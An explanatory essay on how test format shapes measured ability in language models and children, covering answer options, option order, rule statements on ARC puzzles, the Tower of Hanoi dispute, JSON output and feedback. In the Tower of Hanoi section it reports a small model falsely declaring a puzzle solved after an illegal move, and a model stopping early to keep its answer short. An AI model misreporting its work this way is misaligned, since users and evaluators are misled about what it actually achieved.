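Suppose a test-taker knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among *m* options on the rest. The expected score is

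*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

A model that knows 60 percent of the answers will score 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 70 percent with four options, and 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 64 percent with ten. A tester can also turn the formula around to estimate *k* from the score:

*k* = (*s* − 1/*m*)/(1 − 1/*m*)

The correction for guessing can overestimate or underestimate knowledge unless the test-taker either knows the answer or has no idea. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 percent of the questions on a four-option test. If it can rule out two options on each of the others and guesses between the remaining two, it will score about 80 percent, and its corrected score will be 73 percent. If it instead firmly believes a wrong option on each of those questions, it will score 60 percent, and its corrected score will be 47 percent.

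Blind guessing also explains only part of the disagreement on MATH. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the answer to about 52 percent of the problems. If it had guessed blindly among four options on the rest, π would have been about 0.75, far above the 0.26 that Chandak and colleagues measured.

One likely explanation is that models eliminate options. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tried to measure how much this helps. They combined the options from several questions about the same passage into one list and asked the model to assign an answer to each question. Five questions with four options each give a list of 20. An option that is obviously wrong for one question may be a plausible answer to another, so it's harder to find the right answer by ruling out the others.

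Every model scored lower, and the weaker ones lost more. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5 to 92.3 percent and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4 to 46.7 percent. If Qwen2.5-7B had lost only the benefit of blind guessing, the formula predicts a score of about 62.5 percent.

The length of the list doesn't seem to cause the loss. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced all the distractors with correct answers to unrelated questions, every text model scored at least as well on QuALITY as in ordinary multiple choice. They attribute the whole loss to elimination. That is probably too strong, because a pooled list also contains new distractors that fit the passage. When they pooled questions about different passages on another reading test, the models recovered about a third of the loss on average.

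Models are most likely to change rank under pooling when their multiple-choice scores are close and the options help them by different amounts. The rank correlation between the two formats was 0.87 to 0.97 on the four main text benchmarks, but 0.65 to 0.82 on the image and video benchmarks.

### The order of the options

The letter attached to an option can affect whether a model chooses it. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) asked the small model Phi-3-mini what type of energy a radiator gives off, with heat, light, solar and electrical as the options, and rotated them so that each appeared once under every letter. The model answered A all four times, so it was right only when A was heat. Anyone who tested only the original order would have recorded a correct answer and missed this response bias.

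Ok and colleagues studied 41 models across 12 benchmarks. They found that on benchmarks with more than two options, a model's accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 percentage points depending on which letter held the right answer. The order of the options also changed which of two models scored higher in 15.4 percent of comparisons.

Testers often measure this bias by how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters. Ok and colleagues showed that this unevenness combines two different things. If a model always picks the same text, its choice lands once on each letter during a full rotation and adds nothing to the unevenness. Only questions on which the model changes its answer can do that. The standard deviation of the letters' shares therefore equals

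flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model changes its answer, and the positional skew is how unevenly those changed answers are spread across the letters. A model with a flip rate of 40 percent and a skew of 0.05 has the same overall score, 0.02, as one with a flip rate of 10 percent and a skew of 0.20. The first model is much less consistent, although the second has a stronger preference for certain letters.

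One remedy is to estimate how much a model favours each letter and divide this preference out. This makes the answers that change when the options are reordered less skewed toward particular letters, but hardly reduces their number. Another is to ask every question with the options in one order and in reverse, then combine the probabilities. This reduced the number of changes and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also made models more consistently wrong on some questions, raising the share they got wrong in every order by 6.2 points.

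More accurate models change their answers less when the options are reordered. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on the American law school admission test. Shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on their scores. The best models had little room to change, because a model that changes its answer to a question as the options are rotated must get that question wrong at least once. If a model averages 98 percent on five-option questions across all five rotations, it can change its answer on at most 10 percent of the questions.

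A model's answers to individual questions can change even when its overall results barely do. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test of social bias in which one of three options was "unknown". Fixing the order of the options changed the model's overall rate of choosing "unknown" by only about 0.2 points. But on 7.8 percent of the questions, the model switched between choosing "unknown" and giving an answer when only the order changed.

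### When the right answer is missing

Testers can replace the right answer with "none of the above" to check whether a model rejects the remaining options. The result depends heavily on those wrong options, called distractors. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose "none of the above" in 93 to 100 percent of cases when the distractors came at random from elsewhere in the dataset, but in only 7 to 37 percent when lists from a dataset about the European Court of Human Rights kept their original distractors.

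The position of "none of the above" also affects the results, but it doesn't explain the failures. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) moved this option through all four positions in a set of questions about videos. Depending on the position, the model Qwen3-VL-8B detected 18 to 30 percent of the cases where the correct answer was missing.

Models also behave differently when the instructions permit "none of the above" but the list doesn't include it. Eltahir and colleagues removed two of the five right answers from each pooled list and told the models that they could reply "none". Seven of the eight open-weight models still answered 87 to 100 percent of the questions whose right answer had been removed. In ordinary multiple choice with "none of these" printed as an option, every model made this mistake less often, but ten of the eleven wrongly declined more of the questions that did have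 a right answer. The lists also differed in length, so the printed option may not account for the whole change. A "don't know" option raises the further question of how heavily to penalize wrong answers.

### Letters or full answers

A language model can pick an option in two ways. The tester can list the options in the prompt and see which letter the model considers most probable. Or the tester can leave the list out and work out how probable the model finds the full text of each option as a continuation of the question. Longer texts are less probable simply because they contain more tokens, so testers usually average over the tokens. The score of an option *o* with *n* tokens is

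score(*o*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *P*(*o*<sub>*i*</sub> | *Q*, *o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 22 models and eight benchmarks. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6 percent with letters and 40.1 percent with full continuations. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, they averaged 34.4 percent with letters and 70.8 percent with continuations. Chance is 25 percent on both, so a tester who used only letters might conclude that these models know a fair amount about academic subjects and almost nothing about everyday events, while a tester who used only continuations would conclude nearly the opposite.

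Both results make sense given the questions involved. A question that begins "Which of the following" is hard to answer without seeing the alternatives. HellaSwag resembles the text prediction that language models are trained on, and labeling the options with letters makes the task less familiar. For these models, matching an option to its letter may be an auxiliary demand.

The best method also depends on the model. *FIN-bench-v2* (Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues, 2025), a collection of Finnish benchmarks, includes both methods because base models usually do better with continuations, while models trained to follow instructions benefit from seeing the options.

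### The case for multiple choice

Multiple choice remains popular with good reason, because grading it costs little and is objective. A simple program can compare letters and will always give the same mark to the same choice. With free answers, the tester has to trust a judge. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that does well only under answer matching.

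Answer matching also doesn't work for every question. Many multiple-choice questions make sense only with their options, and others have several correct answers. Chandak and colleagues removed these, which eliminated more than half of the questions and left a set with a larger share of science and mathematics. Tasks such as translation, summarising and proving theorems need other methods.

For the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues compared, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with the grading model included. This weakens the cost argument for multiple choice. The models wrote longer responses when they could see the options. They typically solved the problem first, and if their result wasn't on the list, they tried again or went through the options one at a time. A model can therefore use the list to discover that it has made a mistake. Exact grading doesn't require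 ordinary multiple choice either, since a pooled list also allows it and makes wrong answers harder to eliminate.

Giving a model a list of answers is most defensible when picking from a list is the ability that matters. If a company wants a model to sort customer emails into ten fixed categories, a ten-option test is close to the real job. For a model that will answer open questions, the same test is only indirect evidence, and subtracting a fixed amount from the score can't correct for this because the effect of the format varies between tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave models the same questions with and without answer options. With options, their scores were 9.2 points higher on MMLU, but 4.8 points lower on a test of social bias and 19.6 points lower on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Some of each gap may come from the grading,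 since a program read the chosen letters while a judge model graded the free answers.

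## Asking for the answer, the full working or the rule

A tester who removes the answer options still has to decide what the test-taker should produce. In the balance-scale task, a child could say which side will go down, work out both torques aloud, or explain how to predict the result for any arrangement. Some children can do one of these but not another, so the tester's conclusion may depend on which one the test requires.

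### Right grids and intended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three language models for both an answer and a rule on puzzles from ConceptARC. ConceptARC is a simpler relative of ARC, a benchmark that François Chollet published in 2019 to measure humanlike abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

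The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the text version, they received each grid as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. In the image version, they received a picture but still answered in digits. An answer grid counted as right only if every cell was correct and it was in the requested format. The human results came from an earlier study, in which people saw pictures and drew their answers in an editor.

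The researchers then read the rules and sorted them by hand into three classes:

- Correct-intended rules fit the examples and use the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind.
- Correct-unintended rules fit the examples but rely on some other pattern.
- Incorrect rules don't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the grid is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to return the second smallest of the digits that occur least often. This rule fits the examples and gave the right answer, but only because of which digits happened to stand for which colours. Someone looking at the picture could not have used it, because colours have no numerical order.

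At its medium effort setting, o3 got 77.1 percent of the grids right on text, slightly more than the 73 percent people got right with pictures. On images it got only 5.6 percent. When it could also write and run Python code, it scored 75.6 percent on text and 29.2 percent on images. From these scores alone, a tester might conclude that o3 matches people at abstract reasoning when it reads digits and is very bad at it when it looks at pictures.

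The rules suggest a different conclusion. The table shows the percentage of puzzles with a right grid and the percentage with a correct-intended rule, for all three models with Python available. Beger and colleagues report the rule results for text separately for right and wrong grids, and the table combines them.

| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
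|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |

For o3, the gap between text and images is 46 points if we count correct grids but 17 points if we count intended rules. Claude is 21 points behind o3 on text grids but level with it on rules. Claude lost some points for formatting, such as putting brackets around the rows. When Beger and colleagues accepted other formats, Claude's text score without Python rose from 60.2 to 72.5 percent.

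Accuracy overstated o3's competence on text because o3 could get right answers from patterns in the digits that the designers never intended. The published breakdown implies that o3 produced the right grid about 96 percent of the time when it stated an intended rule, but only about 55 percent of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples.

On images, accuracy understated competence because the models often misread the picture, for example by getting the size of the grid wrong or putting an object slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49 percent of o3's image responses and 77 percent of Gemini's. Reading a picture cell by cell is an auxiliary demand if the test is about abstraction. Python probably helped because it let the models use image-processing software.

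Writing out a large grid may be another auxiliary demand. In the "clean up" puzzles, the solver removes stray cells and reproduces everything else. Working from text with Python, o3 got 47 percent of these right, while people got 89 percent. In the counting puzzles, where the answers are often tiny, o3 got 80 percent and people got 61 percent.

The comparison with people is less certain than the comparison between text and images. When o3 produced a correct grid from text, its rule was unintended or incorrect about 27 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for people. But the researchers couldn't classify another 19 percent of the human rules, and the earlier study had collected no rules for wrong grids. People gave both a correct grid and an intended rule in 54 to 68 percent of attempts, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were intended ones, compared with 55 percent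 for o3. People also never saw the digits, and nobody has tested whether they would pick up the same numerical patterns if they did.

The human score of 73 percent is not fixed either. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people. Participants had up to three attempts at each puzzle and were told whether each attempt was right. They solved about 90 percent in a supervised experiment and 80 percent in a larger online one. Many who failed submitted the same wrong grid as others, so people too seem to share rules that the designers did not intend.

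### Whether the stated rule is the rule in use

All this depends on how much a stated rule reveals about how the model found its answer. A model could find the answer one way and then write a plausible rule to describe it. Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed from the stated rule in more than 90 percent of cases for every model, on both text and images. The rules were therefore probably related to the answers, but a rule invented afterwards could fit the grid just as well.

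This problem matters less for the image results. A model that states the intended rule has evidently found it, however it produced the grid. An unintended rule is weaker evidence, because the model may still have been able to find the intended one. When the researchers ran 48 of the text puzzles three times, each model's rule stayed in the same class all three times on only 54 to 56 percent of them. Across four combinations of effort and tools, o3 stated an intended rule at least once for 86 percent of the text puzzles. So o3 often seems able to find the intended rule but doesn't settle on it reliably.

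A better way to test which rule is being used is to change the items so that the competing rules give different answers, as with adding and multiplying on the balance scale. Beger and colleagues ran a partial version of this test on a newer model, GPT-5.2. They replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves the intended rules unchanged but removes any numerical order. Accuracy fell from 77 to 63 percent in one run and from 81 to 67 percent in another. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it fell from about 23 to 15 percent.

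Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles has made models too dependent on the usual digits. That seems likely, but rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read. The researchers did not classify the rules in this experiment. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2 and the three models in the main study, so these percentages don't describe what current systems can do.

### Listing the moves or writing the program

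In 2025, researchers argued about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose full working can be very long even though its rule is short. It has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes, stacked in order of size on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The solution is to move the top *n* − 1 disks to the middle peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the other *n* − 1 disks on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves required, then

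*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle requires at least 7 moves with 3 disks, 255 with 8 and 32,767 with 15. The procedure is the same for any number of disks, and a program that prints all the moves takes only a few lines.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked reasoning models for the complete list of moves and checked every move with a simulator. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens, and ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger puzzles. Beyond a certain size, they also used fewer tokens to work through the puzzle before answering, although they had plenty left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that these models lacked problem-solving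 abilities that generalise to harder puzzles.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) asked for a program instead of a full list of moves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, wrote functions in the programming language Lua to solve the 15-disk puzzle. Lawsen reports very high accuracy but ran too few trials to give a precise figure. Each answer took fewer than 5,000 tokens, while the full list would have taken about 328,000, at about ten tokens per move.

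Lawsen's experiment shows that a model can give the procedure even if it can't list all the moves. The experiment doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen first argued that the instructions would use up the token limit at around seven disks, but this assumed that models write out the list again at every step of their reasoning. Lawsen later corrected the limit to 12 or 13 disks.

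Lawsen's remaining explanation is that models give up early to avoid a long answer. In someone else's replication, one model did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early can't explain all the failures, because it would leave a short list of correct moves, and models also made invalid ones. In a revised version of their paper, which dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks, Shojaee and colleagues reported that with eight disks the first invalid move typically came around move 40 of 255.

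A sharp fall in accuracy doesn't require a sudden loss of ability, however. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect list is

*P*(perfect list) = *p*<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1</sup>

With *p* = 0.99, this gives 73 percent for five disks, 8 percent for eight disks, and almost zero for ten. Lawsen makes a similar calculation for individual tokens. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10 disks, so puzzle size seems to have affected even the early moves.

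*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the last moves had reached. The model still began to struggle at around eight disks, so answer length cannot have been the only problem. But splitting the task also changes it, because the model has to work out from the position alone how far through the solution it is. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed their moves, they began to struggle at four disks. They mostly avoided illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

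Whether a program or a list of moves is the better test depends on the ability being measured. A program shows that the model knows the procedure, but the model may have memorised the code, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. A list of moves shows whether the model can carry out the procedure over many moves without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues defend asking for the moves by comparing it to a teacher making students integrate by hand even though software could do it. This is a reasonable defence of the test, but it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Someone who can explain the puzzle and write the program but loses track at move 40 has trouble with execution, and few people would say they can't reason about the puzzle.

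A complete list can also reveal mistakes that a final answer would hide. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a run in which the small model Qwen3-4B solved the first 22 moves of a seven-disk puzzle correctly and made an illegal move on the 23rd. It made another 40 moves and then declared the puzzle solved, although seven disks need at least 127. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the optimal strategy and asks for each move and the resulting position. This lets the tester distinguish a model that chose the wrong move from one that chose the right move but got the resulting position wrong.

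### Puzzles without a solution

The other main objection to *The Illusion of Thinking* was that some of its items were impossible. In its River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that with a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The study had included these cases and scored every answer to them as a failure. Only a list of moves could earn credit, so even a model that correctly replied that the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero.

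Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from the revised version. They argue that their conclusion still holds because most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, ten times each. It had little trouble with the smallest puzzles, which use a boat for two, and reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

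A longer solution is therefore not necessarily harder to find. The puzzle with a boat for four allows many valid moves, while the smaller puzzles with a boat for three allow very few. The earlier failures with three pairs also can't reflect a general limit on reasoning models, since another model from the same year could solve puzzles of that size.

### Strict output formats

The required format can affect the result even when the tester asks only for a final answer. Companies often want models to reply in JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field so that other software can read it. Several studies have found that requiring this format can affect whether a model solves a mathematics problem, even though the problem itself is the same.

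*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with JSON and similar formats on models that are now old. Strict formats generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks. In a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the reasoning field when it had to produce valid JSON, so it answered before doing any working. On classification tasks, strict formats often did no harm, and Gemini 1.5 Flash got much better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helped by narrowing the possible answers.

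Some of the largest losses came simply from formatting errors. On school mathematics problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87 percent when the prompt only asked for JSON and 23 percent when it specified the fields. About 60 percent of the model's JSON answers to these problems contained formatting errors that prevented software from reading them. Scores improved when the researchers asked a model to repair such answers.

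Newer studies differ on how much the format still matters. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. When the prompt asked for one of these formats, each of the six open-weight models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points of accuracy on average. Of the four commercial models, the oldest lost 5.2 points and the other three, including Claude Haiku 4.5, gained slightly. But in *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that JSON reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's score on hard mathematics problems from 88.7 to 52.5 percent.

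Differences in format help reconcile the two results. Lee and colleagues used simple formats with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's main test required a long set of nested fields for the known values, the approach, and a check of every step. It also limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and 49 percent of Haiku's JSON answers hit that limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku's score rose to 84.0 percent. With a single reasoning field, it scored 90.3 percent, slightly more than in free text. The main problem for Haiku was therefore that the format used up tokens needed for the answer.

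Truncation doesn't explain every loss. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3 to 34.3 percent in Fan's test without hitting the length limit, and raising the limit barely helped. Fan thinks keeping track of the format competes with the reasoning when a problem is already near the limit of a model's ability. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent in both JSON and free text, which fits this idea. But when Fan later repeated the detailed JSON test with Sonnet, the score dropped from 93 percent to between 60 and 63. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the company's service, but Sonnet's scores in the other formats stayed stable, so it's hard to rule out a real effect of the detailed format.

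The evidence that JSON still hurts the best models is weak. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on problems from an American mathematics competition, but that is a difference of seven problems out of 133 and could be due to chance. Fan also cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

A format distorts scores most clearly when it leaves no room for working. GPT-4o scored 56 percent on the hard mathematics problems in free text, 17 percent when its JSON could contain only the answer, and 59 percent when Fan added a single field for reasoning. A tester who used the answer-only version would have recorded less than a third of the score the model got in either of the other formats.

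Testers can also enforce a format by blocking every token that would break it. Lee and colleagues found that for open-weight models, most of the loss in accuracy came from asking for the format. Accuracy was 61.5 percent in free text, 57.3 percent when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7 percent when software also enforced it. But enforcement can greatly reduce a particular model's score. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics with enforced XML because it filled the answer field with remarks about solving the problem instead of an answer.

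One remedy is to let the model answer freely and then ask it to convert the answer into the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. The converted answer is a better measure of mathematical ability, but a company whose product needs the model to answer directly in JSON should test it that way.

Formats can also affect answers to questions with no single right answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used requests such as "Name a tree", for which 94 percent of free-text answers were "oak". The study measured how unusual the answers were in bits, with rarer answers scoring higher. When the models had to reply in a data format, the average fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six of the 44 models changed by a statistically reliable amount, and all six moved towards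 the most common answers.

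## Feedback and worked examples during the test

In the standard balance-scale test, the pin stays in place, so the child never sees which way the beam would have tipped. If the tester pulls the pin after each prediction, the child gets evidence about the right rule. A child who follows Rule I, which compares only the number of weights, expects 3@1 and 3@4 to balance but sees the right side drop. The child may have already known that distance matters but thought the game was about counting, and now sees what the tester wants, or may have just learned that distance matters. The next answer may improve in either case, so the test now measures learning as well as prior knowledge.

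Feedback can correct a rule only on items where the rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose a child predicts which side of a balance scale will go down by adding weight and distance instead of multiplying them. Adding gives the right answer when four weights at distance 2 are set against two at distance 3, so seeing the result gives the child no reason to change. It gives the wrong answer for three weights at distance 2 against one at distance 5, so seeing the side with three weights go down gives the child a reason to start multiplying.

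### What children learn from watching the scale

Li, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Feedback and Operational Experience on Children’s Rule Learning*, randomly assigned 88 children, aged about five, to four conditions. One group only made predictions. A second copied each arrangement onto another scale before predicting. A third made predictions and then saw the scale move, while the experimenter awarded a point or encouraged them to try the next one. The fourth both copied the arrangements and received this feedback. Every child got the same 25 problems in random order, five of each type. The table shows the average number of correct answers for three of the types and for the whole test.

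| Condition | Distance (of 5) | Conflict-distance (of 5) | Conflict-weight (of 5) | Total (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 0.72 | 0.70 | 4.23 | 11.1 |
| Copying | 1.45 | 0.91 | 3.36 | 10.1 |
| Feedback | 2.45 | 0.81 | 3.50 | 12.0 |
| Copying and feedback | 4.35 | 2.40 | 3.05 | 15.9 |

Feedback alone raised the total by less than one point, but it more than tripled the score on distance problems. Children who got feedback and also copied the arrangements did much better on distance problems, but worse than children who got only feedback on conflict-weight problems, where the heavier side goes down. They had probably noticed that distance matters without learning when weight matters more.

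Accuracy on distance problems rose during the test in both groups with feedback and stayed flat in the other two. The average could rise gradually either because each child learned gradually or because children switched suddenly at different moments. Change during the test also makes children harder to classify. Li and colleagues counted a child as using Rule II if they answered at least four of the five distance problems correctly, and about 30 percent of the feedback group met this standard. A child who got the first two wrong and the next three right would not have met it, even if they were using Rule II by the end.

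The experiment had no later test without feedback, so it can't show whether the children kept what they had learned. Jansen and colleagues did include one, testing 420 children aged six to ten before and after a set of practice items and again two weeks later. Some classes saw the scale tip after each practice item and others did not. The researchers used latent class analysis to work out which rule each child followed.

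Children who started with Rule I could improve without feedback. About 46 percent of them moved to Rule II after practice items with equal weights and increasingly different distances, and the researchers found no additional effect of seeing the scale tip. Children who started with Rule II usually needed feedback. After practice items that set weight against distance, 58 percent of them moved to Rule III if they saw the result, compared with 12 percent if they didn't.

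The change to Rule II usually lasted. Of 35 children who had moved from Rule I to Rule II, 29 still used Rule II two weeks later. But of 23 who had moved from Rule II to Rule III, 19 went back to Rule II and the other four based their answers on distance. These children had learned from watching the scale that the heavier side doesn't always go down, but not how to combine weight and distance. A tester who stopped after the second test would have credited them with an advance that they soon lost.

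Even a lasting change doesn't show whether a child had the ability beforehand. The Rule I children may have needed only a reminder that distance matters, or they may have worked it out from the practice items. The later test was also an imperfect measure of practice's effect. Of 86 children who used Rule I both before and just after practice, 24 used Rule II two weeks later. Some may have kept thinking about the problems or discussed them with classmates, and the analysis may have misclassified others.

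### The same task on paper and online

Hofman and colleagues found that 36 percent of children answered conflict items by weight alone on a paper test without feedback. Only 4.2 percent did so in Math Garden, an online learning game that showed the correct answer after every response.

The class matching Rule I also disappeared. The online answers formed four classes that mostly resembled variations of Rule III, and the model could not assign children to them very clearly. Average membership probabilities ranged from 0.58 to 0.64, compared with 0.95 for the Rule I class on paper. But no online class matched Rule IV, so the game had not led the children to use multiplication.

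Feedback may not be the reason fewer children used Rule I in the game. The game also had a time limit of 20 seconds per item, and it rewarded correct answers and punished wrong ones, with larger rewards and punishments for faster answers. A child in a hurry may rely on a rough impression of both sides instead of counting weights.

The children had also practised far more. Of the 667 whose answers the researchers analysed, 603 had played the game before the study, and the children had completed about 800 items on average. Practice alone might explain part of the difference, since the Rule I children in the study by Jansen and colleagues improved after seeing a few suitable items without feedback. In the online game, a child's class was related to how much the child had practised but not to age.

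The online children were also younger, with about two thirds under ten, compared with just over a quarter of those who took the paper test. This makes the result more surprising, because younger children usually rely more on weight. The researchers had also excluded 141 online children who did badly on the easiest items.

Hofman and colleagues say they did not design the study to isolate any of these influences. To measure the effect of feedback, they would have had to randomly assign children to two versions of the game that differed only in whether they showed the correct answer.

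### When feedback is hard to predict

Feedback doesn't always help people find the right rule, even if it is usually correct. In *The Role of Feedback Contingency in Perceptual Category Learning*, Ashby and Vucovich (2016) showed students 600 striped discs and asked them to sort each into category A or B. A high tone meant the answer was correct, and a low tone meant it was wrong. In one task, the best rule was to answer A for narrow stripes and B for wide ones. In another, the students had to combine the width and angle of the stripes in a way that is hard to put into words.

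The best rule correctly classified only 80 percent of the discs. The other 20 percent were exceptions that belonged to the opposite category. For half the students, the exceptions were mostly near the boundary between the categories, where the stripes were neither clearly narrow nor wide. For the others, the exceptions were scattered at random, so even a disc with very wide stripes could be an A. Psychologists call the first group's feedback highly contingent, because someone who has learned the rule can usually predict whether an answer will be marked right. The discs and the best possible score were the same for both groups.

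When the exceptions were near the boundary, 13 of 20 students got at least 70 percent right over the last 100 discs of the stripe-width task. When the exceptions were scattered, only four of 20 did. In the harder task, ten of 20 students reached 70 percent with exceptions near the boundary, and one of 20 did with scattered ones. A second experiment left a gap around the boundary so that students who slightly misjudged a disc would not benefit from having the exceptions there. In its stripe-width task, 22 of 25 students reached 70 percent with exceptions near the boundary, while only five of 30 learned well with scattered ones.

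Ashby and Vucovich suggest that a student who gets a borderline disc wrong can blame their eyesight and keep the rule, while one who gets an obvious disc wrong is likely to think the rule is wrong and drop it. The students who failed could presumably tell wide stripes from narrow ones, so their scores reflect what they could learn from this feedback rather than what they could see. Feedback from an answer key with mistakes may cause the same problem, especially if the mistakes affect easy items.

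### Examples in a model's prompt

Testers often put a few solved examples in a language model's prompt before the question. The examples can show the model which task the tester has in mind. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the unfinished sentence "Albert Einstein was", which could continue with "German" or with a profession. If the prompt first describes Nikola Tesla as an inventor, Isaac Newton as a mathematician and Marie Curie as a chemist, the model can infer that it should give a profession, even though the examples teach it nothing about Einstein.

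Examples can also teach something new, such as an arbitrary code the tester has just invented. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes earlier research that separated recognising a task from learning one. Models could recognise a familiar task even when the examples lacked the correct answers, but they could also learn pairings of questions and answers that they had not learned in training.

Worked examples may no longer help much on reasoning problems. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) gave recent models the same questions with and without eight worked examples. With a few exceptions, the models did as well or better without them, and changing the number of examples rarely helped. The study concludes that the examples mainly showed strong models how to format their answers. That can still raise a score when the scoring software is strict about format, even if the reasoning is no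 better.

### Second attempts

When a tester tells a model that its answer is wrong and lets it try again, the score may rise only because the model got another attempt. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts, using 13 open-weight models and four benchmarks. Each model had up to ten attempts at a problem. In one condition, it saw its earlier attempt and tried again without feedback. In the second, it wrote its own feedback, and in the third, it got feedback from a different model acting as a teacher. The researchers told the teachers not to reveal the answer. The table shows the models' average gain, in percentage points, from the first attempt to the end.

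| Benchmark | Retrying without comments | Own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

If *a*<sub>1</sub> is the accuracy on the first attempt, *a*<sub>R</sub> the accuracy after retrying without comments, and *a*<sub>F</sub> the accuracy after feedback, then

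*a*<sub>F</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub> = (*a*<sub>R</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>) + (*a*<sub>F</sub> − *a*<sub>R</sub>)

On Omni-MATH, about 21 of the 37 points gained came from retrying, and only the other 16 came from the best teacher's feedback. Retrying also accounted for roughly half of the gain on the other benchmarks. The 16 points are probably a somewhat high estimate of what a good teacher adds, because the researchers picked the best teacher for each model after seeing the results.

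Allowing feedback can also change which model looks better. GPT-OSS-120B solved more problems than Gemma4-31B on the first attempt on three of the four benchmarks, but Gemma4-31B usually gained much more from feedback and finished ahead. Cupiał and colleagues treat solving a problem immediately and using feedback as separate abilities, which a single score after ten attempts combines.

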